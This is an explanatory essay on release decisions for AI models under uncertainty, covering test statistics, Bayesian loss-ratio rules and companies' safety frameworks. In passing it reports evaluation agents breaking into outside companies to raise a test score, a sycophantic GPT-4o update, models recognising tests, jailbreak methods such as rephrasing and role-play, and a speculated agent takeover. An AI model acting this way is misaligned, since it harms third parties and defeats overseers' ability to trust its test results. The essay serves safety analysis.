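# Deciding under uncertainty when an AI system is safe enough to release

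## What a release decision involves and how it can go wrong

A release decision determines whether people outside a development team can use an AI model, which people can, and on what terms. Developers usually make it, though governments have begun to take part. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a catalogue of unsettled questions about the most capable models, notes that developers decide under uncertainty about what a system will do once it is in use, and that some regulators now require companies to give their reasons for going ahead. Nobody can show that a model is free of risk, so the practical question is whether it is safe enough. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that risks never fall to precisely zero.

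Suppose a developer has finished a new chat model. Testers gave it 520 prompts, each asking for help with something harmful, and it gave no harmful answers. AdvBench, a widely used public set of such prompts, is the same size. The developer now plans to release the model to the public, and it will hold 100 million conversations a week.

The makers know how the model answered those 520 prompts, as judged by one scoring method, but not its harm rate, which is the share of uses in which it does the harmful thing in question. Suppose each conversation is one prompt and the true rate is one in 100,000. The model would then give about 1,000 harmful answers in 100 million conversations a week, yet it would have more than a 99% chance of giving none in the 520-prompt test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a clean record on a test of this size leaves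 harm rates of up to 0.57% plausible at 95% confidence, which here would mean about 570,000 harmful conversations a week. The makers also do not know whether the public will ask the kinds of things the testers asked, or whether the model can cause kinds of harm that the 520 prompts did not test for.

### Levels of access

A developer has options between withholding a model and releasing it fully. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, ranging from fully closed through staged, hosted and downloadable to fully open. It also describes a tension across these levels between concentrating power and limiting risk. Sorting the levels by who gets the model and what the developer can take back helps with a release decision.

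| Level | Who can use the model | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and systems | Any further use |
| Named partners | Organisations the developer picks one by one | Any further use |
| Paying customers | Anyone who opens an account and pays | Any further use, at some cost to businesses that rely on the model |
| General public | Anyone | Any further use, after exposure on a very large scale |
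| Downloadable weights | Anyone who has a copy | Nothing |

At the first four levels, the model runs on computers that the developer controls or can cut off. Researchers call this structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes it as access through an interface that lets the developer enforce rules, monitor use and revoke permission. Developers can withdraw models released at these levels, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when the US government placed export controls on its most capable models. Two weeks later, the company restored Fable 5 to users worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5 came back only for a set of US organisations (The Free Press Journal, *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs*), which put the company's two models at different levels.

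Withdrawing a model stops further use but does not reverse what it has already done. This is true even of internal use, which many people would not count as release. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still evaluating internally broke into the outside companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test in which neither company had agreed to take part.

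Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run and alter it without the developer. OpenAI released two models with downloadable weights in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that determined attackers could retrain them to get past their refusals, and that OpenAI would then have no way to add safeguards or revoke access. So besides testing the larger model as shipped, OpenAI's staff retrained it as an attacker might and checked whether the altered version reached the company's danger thresholds for biological, chemical or cyber capability. They concluded that it did not. The extra test makes sense for this kind of release, because the developer is also releasing whatever others later turn the model into.

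### The two errors

A developer can err by releasing a model that is too dangerous (an unsafe release) or by holding back one that is safe enough (a needless delay).

Much of the harm from an unsafe release falls on people who had no part in the decision, both users who trusted the model and third parties such as Hugging Face. It also harms the developer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July breach forced the company to pause its own model training. A needless delay hurts the people the model would have helped and reduces the developer's revenue. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) discusses both errors. Amodei argues against slowness by citing his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later, but he also calls building AI too fast "reckless".

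A developer loses sales for every week it delays a release, while outsiders absorb part of the harm from a bad one, so its private incentives favour releasing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of risk management. Regulators face a related problem, which the report calls the "evidence dilemma". Rules made too early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

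Unsafe releases are also easier to identify afterwards than needless delays. An unsafe release produces incidents that investigators can count, but a needless delay leaves almost no record because nobody observes how the withheld model would have behaved. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that people rarely consider the harm that inaction can cause, which some call "invisible graveyards". A list of past mistakes will therefore contain more unsafe releases than needless delays, whichever error was more common.

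Kaur compares the two errors using one number, the loss ratio (L), which is the harm from an unsafe release divided by the harm from a needless delay. For someone who thinks an unsafe release is a hundred times worse, L is 100. The same model can have a different L at each level of access. L should be higher for downloadable weights than for a hosted model, because the developer can stop the harm from a hosted model after noticing it but can't do this once people have downloaded the weights.

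### Four sources of doubt

Chance is the easiest source of doubt to calculate. Kaur puts the probability that a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts will not misbehave in a set of 520 at 59%. With about 3,000 prompts, that probability would fall to 5%.

A release decision can also go wrong because tests differ from real use. If the example model failed only in a language that none of the 520 prompts used, its tests would show no failures whether 1% or 90% of the public wrote in that language. Kaur states mathematically that a clean result limits the harm rate on the kind of prompt tested, but doesn't limit the rate in real use without an added assumption that connects the two. Models can widen the gap between tests and real use if they can tell the two apart. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, which means that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before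 release.

A developer can also draw the wrong conclusion from good tests. The example model refused 520 harmful requests, but it may have learned only to refuse requests phrased in familiar ways, so its developer could be wrong to conclude that it has learned to avoid harm. Attackers have got past refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or presenting it as role-play, which is evidence that a model can learn to refuse familiar phrasings without learning to avoid harm. Similar errors can occur at any step from result to conclusion, including in a safety case, the written argument that some developers now prepare to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

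The remaining doubt concerns harms that nobody has built a test for. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update did well in standard evaluations, and a small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to set beside that impression, and it launched the update based on the users' reactions. Staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk for some time, but no one had made avoiding it a condition of release.

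ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at that point, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on a Friday. By Sunday staff could see the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because OpenAI hosted the model, it could undo the release within days, but not the conversations people had already had with it.

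More testing of the same kind reduces only the doubt that comes from chance. If the makers of the example model ran 520,000 similar prompts and again saw no failure, they could be confident that the harm rate on such prompts was below about one in 170,000. They would know no more than before about users who write differently, mistakes in their own argument, or sycophancy. Similarly, in the GPT-4o episode, a larger trial of whether users liked the new version would probably have produced the same reassuring result, only more precisely.

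### How a test result should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for revising a belief in the light of evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds that a model is unsafe are the probability that it is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and a probability of 10% is odds of one to nine, or about 0.11. The prior odds are the odds one would give before seeing the test result; the posterior odds are those one should give afterwards. Between them stands the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the result is if the model is unsafe, divided by how probable it is if the model is safe:

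posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Kaur calls the model unsafe if its harm rate is 0.1% and safe if the rate is 0.05%, because a halving is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. An unsafe model would have a 59% chance of producing a clean record on the 520 prompts, and a safe one would have a 77% chance. Dividing 59 by 77 gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which matches the 77% because one harm rate is half the other. Someone who began at even odds that the model is unsafe should now hold odds of 0.77, a probability of about 44%, which is six percentage points lower than before.

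A colleague who began with a 10% probability ends at about 8%. The two still disagree nearly as much as they did before the test, because both kinds of model would probably produce this result. The prior has to come from something other than the test, such as how earlier models of similar design behaved.

The calculation above allows only for chance. The other doubts affect the likelihood ratio, usually moving it towards 1, the value at which a result carries no information. If an unsafe model could recognise the test and behave well throughout, it would pass about as reliably as a safe one, so a clean record should leave the odds unchanged.

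### Epistemic humility

Epistemic humility in a release decision means holding no more confidence than the evidence supports, and choosing steps that remain acceptable if one's estimate turns out to be wrong. The idea is at least as old as Plato's *Apology*, in which Socrates decides that his only advantage over the politicians and craftsmen of Athens is that he does not claim to know what he does not know. By this standard, the makers of the example model can say "we saw no harmful answer to 520 prompts of this type" but not "the model is safe". They also have a reason to prefer a hosted release to downloadable weights, because they can withdraw only the hosted release if their estimate turns out to be wrong.

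A developer has to decide despite uncertainty, because certainty will not arrive. One that holds a model back until it is certain has chosen delay, with whatever losses that brings if the model was safe enough. The two people in the worked example, whose estimates are 44% and 8%, both have to act on those numbers. They can act in small steps, but they have to weigh waiting like any other option.

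People have also cited humility as a reason to release. Jang's essay, written for the launch of a new image generator in March 2025, explained OpenAI's looser content rules as a way of admitting "how much we don't know" about what users would do with it, and of preparing to adapt. She quoted a colleague's remark that ships are safest in the harbour but that this is not what ships are for. A month later, OpenAI released the sycophantic update. That was a different product decision and does not refute her, but it supports only the part of her argument about adapting, which OpenAI did within days. Its mistake was to treat users' approval as better evidence than its own testers' unease, and it has since committed to blocking launches over such qualitative warnings even when the metrics look good.

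Predictions of harm deserve the same scrutiny as predictions of safety. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but argue that a restriction based on anticipated harm needs a stronger justification than one based on demonstrated harm. They reason that the anticipated harm may never come, or may come in another form, while the public loses the benefits either way. Their main historical example is the US government's restriction of encryption software, which it feared would shelter criminals. The government opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, but courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption went on to support online banking and commerce. In an earlier essay for the Institute, *AI as Normal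 Technology*, they warned that drastic measures could make matters much worse if the forecast behind them is wrong, and named reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right.

Encryption is only one example, chosen because the fears about it proved exaggerated, and the argument is aimed at governments. A developer that withholds its own model does not restrict anyone else's liberty, so the demand for extra justification has less force there, although the lost benefits are just as real. Kapoor and Narayanan also wrote in May 2026, two months before one anticipated harm occurred in the Hugging Face breach. Their standard is still useful for assessing what people have since said about the breach. Amodei grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet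 with a network of hijacked computers. He is extrapolating from the breach and gives no probability for such a takeover. A developer who withheld a model because of this risk would need to estimate its probability and say what evidence would lower the estimate.

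## Setting the standard before the tests are run

A test result alone does not settle whether to release a model. In the worked example above, two people saw the same clean record, but one ended with a 44% probability that the model was unsafe and the other with 8%. Either could still favour or oppose release, depending on how bad they think it would be to release an unsafe model or withhold a safe one. A release standard sets which decision follows from a given probability, and a developer can write one before running any tests.

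### The expected-loss rule

Each option has an expected loss, which is the cost of getting it wrong multiplied by the probability of getting it wrong. Someone who wants the smaller expected loss should release the model when

P(unsafe) × cost of an unsafe release ≤ P(safe) × cost of a needless delay

Dividing both sides by P(safe) and by the cost of an unsafe release leaves the posterior odds on the left. On the right it leaves the cost of delay divided by the cost of an unsafe release, which is 1/L:

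posterior odds ≤ 1/L

Since the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, Kaur rewrites the rule as a demand on the test result:

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

If L = 100, someone who starts at even odds that the model is unsafe needs a likelihood ratio of 1/(100 × 1), or 0.01, a result a hundred times less probable from an unsafe model than from a safe one. Someone who starts at odds of 1 to 9 needs 1/(100 × 1/9), or 0.09, a result about eleven times less probable. Both would then have posterior odds of 1 to 100, a probability of just under 1%. The clean record on 520 prompts had a likelihood ratio of 0.77, so it meets neither requirement. Kaur converts such requirements into numbers of test prompts, which range from hundreds to tens of thousands depending on how rare the harm is.

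The same record can be enough for one kind of release but not another. Suppose the person with the 10% prior sets L at 10 for a release to a few named partners and at 1,000 for downloadable weights. The rule then requires 0.9 for the partners, which the 520-prompt record meets, and 0.009 for the weights, which it falls far short of. L also depends on the length of the delay. Waiting two weeks instead of four roughly halves the loss from delay and so roughly doubles L, which makes a short extra check easier for a developer to justify than a long one.

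If the prior odds are already below 1/L, the rule permits release without any test. That is logically correct, but it is a reason to make people defend a low prior before anyone relies on it.

### Values in the evidence

L expresses how much one harm matters compared with another, which no test can measure. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists face the same problem whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Rudner's examples, people rightly want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of being wrong in accepting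 or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. One hypothesis may bear on many decisions with different stakes, so no single level of evidence could suit them all. The expected-loss rule divides the work in the same way, with testers reporting a likelihood ratio and the person responsible for the release supplying L. Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply, and thought that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted the claim that the probability is that number.

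Heather Douglas gave Rudner's side a practical example in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). In research on whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours makes dioxins look more dangerous. A view about whether it is worse to overstate or understate the danger can therefore affect the data before anyone calculates a probability.

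AI testers also have to classify borderline cases. Kaur points out that a stricter judge, which flags borderline answers as harmful, yields a higher harm rate for the same model. So Jeffrey's division of labour works only in part. Testers can improve it by giving the decision-maker the model's answers and the scoring rule along with the harm rate, so that the decision-maker can check what the rate would have been under a stricter rule.

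### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses. The precautionary principle is the best-known proposal for assigning that burden. In its weaker form, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, went further and placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

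The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle rules out every option, because delay also does harm. A regulator who waits for more proof that a drug is safe protects some patients from side effects but leaves others untreated.

Defenders have mostly replied by narrowing the precautionary principle. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), limits it to choices where nobody can assign reliable probabilities, some outcomes would be unacceptable, and people care relatively little about what they would gain by taking the risk. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), adds that the principle must not forbid the precautions it recommends. Sunstein accepts a version for catastrophes. Releasing an ordinary chat model probably doesn't meet Gardiner's conditions, because its users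 would lose a good deal by waiting. Releasing a model that might help someone start a pandemic comes closer to meeting them.

The expected-loss rule already counts the harm from delay, so Sunstein's objection doesn't apply to it. The rule also determines who has the burden of proof. If L × prior odds is above 1, it favours holding the model back until there is enough evidence of safety, and people who want to release the model must supply that evidence. At L = 100, this happens whenever the prior probability of "unsafe" is above about 1%. With a prior of one in 1,000, the product is only 0.1, and opponents of release would need evidence ten times more probable from an unsafe model than from a safe one. People have argued over who must prove what since at least 2019, when OpenAI decided to hold back GPT-2, and much of that argument is therefore about whether this product is above 1.

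In May 2025, Anthropic's own rules required it to show that a new model did not need stricter safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), then in force, committed the company not to deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. These measures were grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The stricter ASL-3 measures applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Since October 2024, according to the changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic had also required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from such a threshold. Staff could not make that case for Claude Opus 4 because, although they had not established that it was over the threshold, they could no longer rule this out as they had for earlier models.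 Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May with the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

This was an easier decision than choosing between releasing the model and withholding it. Unnecessary safeguards block some legitimate researchers' questions and use computing power, but they do far less harm than an unnecessary delay. Leaving out safeguards that the model needed could have done as much harm as any other unsafe release. The loss ratio was therefore very high, and even a small probability that Opus 4 needed the safeguards was enough to justify them. This reasoning does not establish whether the safeguards were good enough.

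### Risk limits, capability thresholds and comparisons

Developers rarely publish an L or a prior. They more often state a limit on risk, a limit on capability, or a comparison with other models.

A numerical risk limit sets the highest acceptable probability of a given harm, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an incident that kills 1,000 people. Nuclear and aviation regulators use such limits. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung support them in principle because they directly address what people care about, but judge estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide releases. If one competent team puts the chance of the incident at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000, the same model fails by the first estimate and passes by the second. Koessler and her colleagues recommend that companies use risk limits to help set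 capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the safety policies of 12 AI companies for the organisation SaferAI. They found that no company expressed the risk it would tolerate as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but it does not say what probability of such harm it would accept.

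A capability threshold describes something a model must not be able to do unless the developer adds safeguards. Testers can check this more directly than they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. But the risk also depends on who might misuse the model and what other resources they have, and Stelling and colleagues gave 10 of the 12 companies a score of 10% or less for monitoring such outside factors. Many thresholds are also so vague, using phrases like "meaningful uplift", that the company has to decide after testing how much help counts as meaningful.

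Even a detailed threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is crossed if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI to progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If models would normally improve by a factor of nine in a year (three from more computing power, multiplied by three from better algorithms), they would have to improve by a factor of 81.

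In documentation dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic stated that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met this threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. In a share prospectus filed the next day, it stated that the company had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, observes that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second the direction of the company's research.

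Outside evaluators also had trouble interpreting the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation group METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's staff had extensive access to private data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

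OpenAI made one of its thresholds for AI self-improvement more precise. Stelling and colleagues report that it requires a gain equal to a full model generation in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months. But the acceleration would have been under way for months before anyone could confirm that the threshold had been met. Anthropic's "observe or expect" wording allows an earlier warning but depends on a forecast.

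The remaining approach is to compare a model with those already available. If people can get the same dangerous help from a rival's model, withholding a new one prevents little harm. This argument is reasonable for a single release but fails over a series, because each release becomes the baseline for the next. Suppose every developer may release a model up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market. Without anyone breaking the rule, the riskiest model can be 2.6 times as risky as the original after ten releases and 6.7 times after twenty. A developer that releases an overly risky model by mistake also lowers the standard for every later release.

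Stelling and colleagues found clauses of this type in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, on the grounds that it would then add little to the risk. A fixed baseline keeps a rival's release from lowering the standard. Under its 2026 policy, for example, Anthropic compares the help a model gives towards novel biological weapons with what a team could do using the best models of 2023.

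### What the companies' frameworks require

Companies write these frameworks themselves, although some laws now refer to them. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic listed version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July, as the current one. The first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace.

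Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The most demanding standard, "a strong argument" that a model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely, is a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it unilaterally. It does promise to delay in two situations involving highly capable models, meaning those past the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make the strong argument or loses its lead. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

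In other cases Anthropic mainly has to explain its decisions to the public. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that states how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If a comparison with rivals' models plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the report. Anthropic has also promised to say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from rivals' models. This approach resembles the expected-loss rule because it weighs risk against benefit, but it includes no numbers that an outsider could use to work out in advance what a decision should be.

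The highest capability threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is Critical, and Stelling and colleagues note a commitment to halt further development at that level. OpenAI had to apply it in 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published that August, disclosed early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. The same month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%.

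By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained that the model, given the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still planned to release it, with stronger safeguards. So in practice the threshold has raised the level of protection the company requires but has not barred release.

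Google DeepMind's framework, in the version that Stelling and colleagues graded, sets "critical capability levels" for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. The company links these levels to recommended degrees of security against theft of the model, but lists safeguards for release only as measures it "may" take. It also sets levels for misaligned models, which might pursue goals their developers did not intend. It describes these levels as exploratory and sets no criteria for how much misalignment risk it would accept.

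Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored 34% overall, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%, and the median was 18%. The top score for proof that safeguards against misuse are sufficient was 25%, which means that a company partly addressed the point, with sparse detail. These three companies shared that score with Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable targets, such as allowing at most 1% of attempts to trick a model past its safeguards to succeed. OpenAI scored 50% for proof that it could keep control of a misaligned model, because it described what its safeguards should achieve, and no other company scored above 10%.

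These grades measure written commitments. They don't measure whether a company keeps those commitments or has good practices it hasn't written down. Anthropic's grades are for its 2025 policy. Some of the criteria may be beyond what anyone currently knows how to do, since a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would still score only 54%. But the low scores for proof that safeguards are sufficient show a real gap in the capability-threshold approach, which relies on the safeguards that a threshold triggers. When Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous, it added protections. If nobody can show that such protections are sufficient, adding them replaces part of the doubt about the model with doubt about the protections.

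### Where prior odds come from

The rule also needs prior odds, and experts disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic treated the question as open, with scenarios ranging from one in which existing techniques are largely sufficient to one in which the problem has no solution. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 50% on his own judgement, and at 10% to 20% after accounting for other people's opinions. In a July 2025 interview, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0% to 10%, and said that people without training in forecasting are bad at estimating anything below 10%. With L at 100, the decision depends on whether the probability is above or below about 1%, which is well within the range he says untrained people estimate badly.

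These figures describe the future of AI in general, so they are the wrong prior to use in the rule for a single model. Amodei argues that the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, and he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, the prior has to be specific to a model and its safeguards, and two developers with equally capable models could reasonably start from different odds.

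Experience with earlier models is the natural starting point for a prior. The *Risk Report* (2026) argues that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to detect. The argument is based partly on experience with previous models, partly on experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, and partly on an assessment of the current models. Only the first two can inform a prior, because the assessment is a test result. Using it both to lower the prior and in the likelihood ratio would count the same evidence twice.

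A record of safe predecessors is also weaker evidence that a much more capable model is safe. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its argument that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. It also uses the phrase "very unlikely", which one reader may take to mean 5% and another 0.1%. At L = 100, the first reader needs a likelihood ratio of 0.19 before release, while the second needs no test.

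Averaging does not remove the disagreement. Suppose one expert gives a 50% probability that a model is unsafe and another gives 1%. The ordinary average is 25.5%, which at L = 100 requires a likelihood ratio of 0.03. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds (multiply them and take the square root), which gives about 9% and requires a ratio of 0.1. The required strength of evidence therefore differs more than threefold between the two methods, and neither is obviously right. It is more honest to keep both priors and check whether they lead to different decisions.

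### Are the numbers invented?

L and the prior are judgements, so a rule that uses them can look more precise than it is. How much this matters depends on the evidence, and a developer can find out by varying both numbers. The table gives the likelihood ratio that the rule requires for a range of values.

| Loss ratio | Prior 50% | Prior 10% | Prior 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | No evidence needed |
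| L = 100 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| L = 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.099 |

The clean record on 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of 0.77 and justifies release in three of the nine cases. The critic is right about this result, because the decision depends almost entirely on the invented numbers. A likelihood ratio of 0.05 would justify release in six cases and one of 0.005 in eight, so the invented numbers matter less as the evidence gets stronger.

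People who disagree about both numbers can also agree about a release, because only the product of the two matters. Someone with L = 10 and a 50% prior needs almost the same evidence as someone with L = 1,000 and a 1% prior.

Instead of choosing a prior, the developer can work out which priors would justify release. At L = 100, the 520-prompt record justifies release only for people whose prior was below about 1.3%. A critic can then ask whether a prior that low is believable without proposing another. Even a developer who refuses to use numbers acts as if L × prior odds were below 1.3 by releasing the model on this record.

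### Committing in advance

The table's flexibility makes it useful but also easy to abuse. A team that sees a likelihood ratio of 0.77 for the example model could justify releasing it by deciding that its prior was 1% rather than 10%, since either figure would look reasonable in a report. Kaur therefore recommends that developers register their harm categories, the harm rates they aim to detect, their sampling strategy and their decision criteria before they decide on deployment. Medicine adopted the same practice for drug trials after disasters such as thalidomide, which had followed approvals based on small trials where no harm was observed.

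Developers do sometimes change their standards close to a release. Stelling and colleagues report that a draft of xAI's framework included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capability, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. On 14 May 2025, eight days before applying its ASL-3 security standard to Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and much less from employees stealing the model. That is plausible, but the timing makes it hard for outsiders to know whether Anthropic would have reached the same view with no release approaching.

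Companies sometimes revise their standards because they have learned something. Anthropic decided in 2024 that an early threshold, for models able to copy themselves and survive without human help, had been set too low to require stricter safeguards. It has revised its definition of automated research twice in 2026 and says the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also stopped asking its board to approve evaluations in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often. That is a good reason to leave the choice of tests open, but a much weaker reason to leave open the loss ratio, the scoring rule or the result that would stop a release, since none of these depends on the latest test. When a company does change one of them, it can publish the reason and report how the model would have fared under the old version. Stelling and colleagues found that without such a log, outsiders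 cannot easily tell whether a company has corrected its standard or weakened it.

For the example model, the developer might write down that a public release has an L of 100 and a prior of 10%, so the likelihood ratio must be 0.09 or lower, and that borderline answers count as harmful. It might add that if the ratio is too high for public release, the model can go only to named partners, for whom L is 10 and a ratio of 0.9 or lower is enough. The clean record gave a ratio of 0.77, so the developer would release the model only to the partners.

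## Working out what a clean test record shows

The example developer needs to lower its likelihood ratio from 0.77 to 0.09 for a public release. The obvious way is to run more prompts, and how many it needs depends mainly on how rare the harm is.

### The rule of three

Let p be the harm rate on the kind of prompt the testers used. Each prompt then has a probability of 1 − p of producing no harm. If the prompts are independent, so that the result of one does not change the probability of harm on another, the probabilities multiply. The probability of a clean record on n prompts is

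(1 − p)^n

The upper bound at 95% confidence is the harm rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors' attention in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who read about operations with no complications, or who have not yet had a disaster of their own. The paper gave the rule for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has done an operation 50 times without a death can rule out only death rates above about 6%.

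For 520 prompts, the rule gives 0.58% and the exact formula gives 0.57%. The earlier figure of 570,000 harmful conversations a week is based on the exact result and on the assumption that the public's prompts resemble the testers'.

An upper bound is the highest plausible harm rate, not the best estimate of it. The example model's rate could be anything from zero to 0.57%, and someone who began by thinking every rate equally likely would now expect about 0.19%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use upper bounds to be cautious can make worse decisions. Suppose a new model has given no harmful answers to 100 prompts, while the model it would replace has given two in 2,000. The upper bounds are about 3% for the new model and 0.3% for the old one. A developer who compared these bounds would keep the old model, although the new one may look worse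 only because it has had fewer tests.

Adding bounds together causes a similar problem because it compounds their pessimism, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. A developer with 520 clean prompts in each of ten harm categories could add the ten bounds and report a possible harm rate of 5.7%, but all ten rates are very unlikely to be at their limits.

### How many clean prompts a decision needs

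The same formula gives the likelihood ratio of a clean record:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − unsafe rate) / (1 − safe rate)]^n

Kaur solves this for n, the number of prompts needed to reach a given result. In the table, a safe model again has half the harm rate of an unsafe one.

| What a clean record achieves | Unsafe rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of 0.5 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
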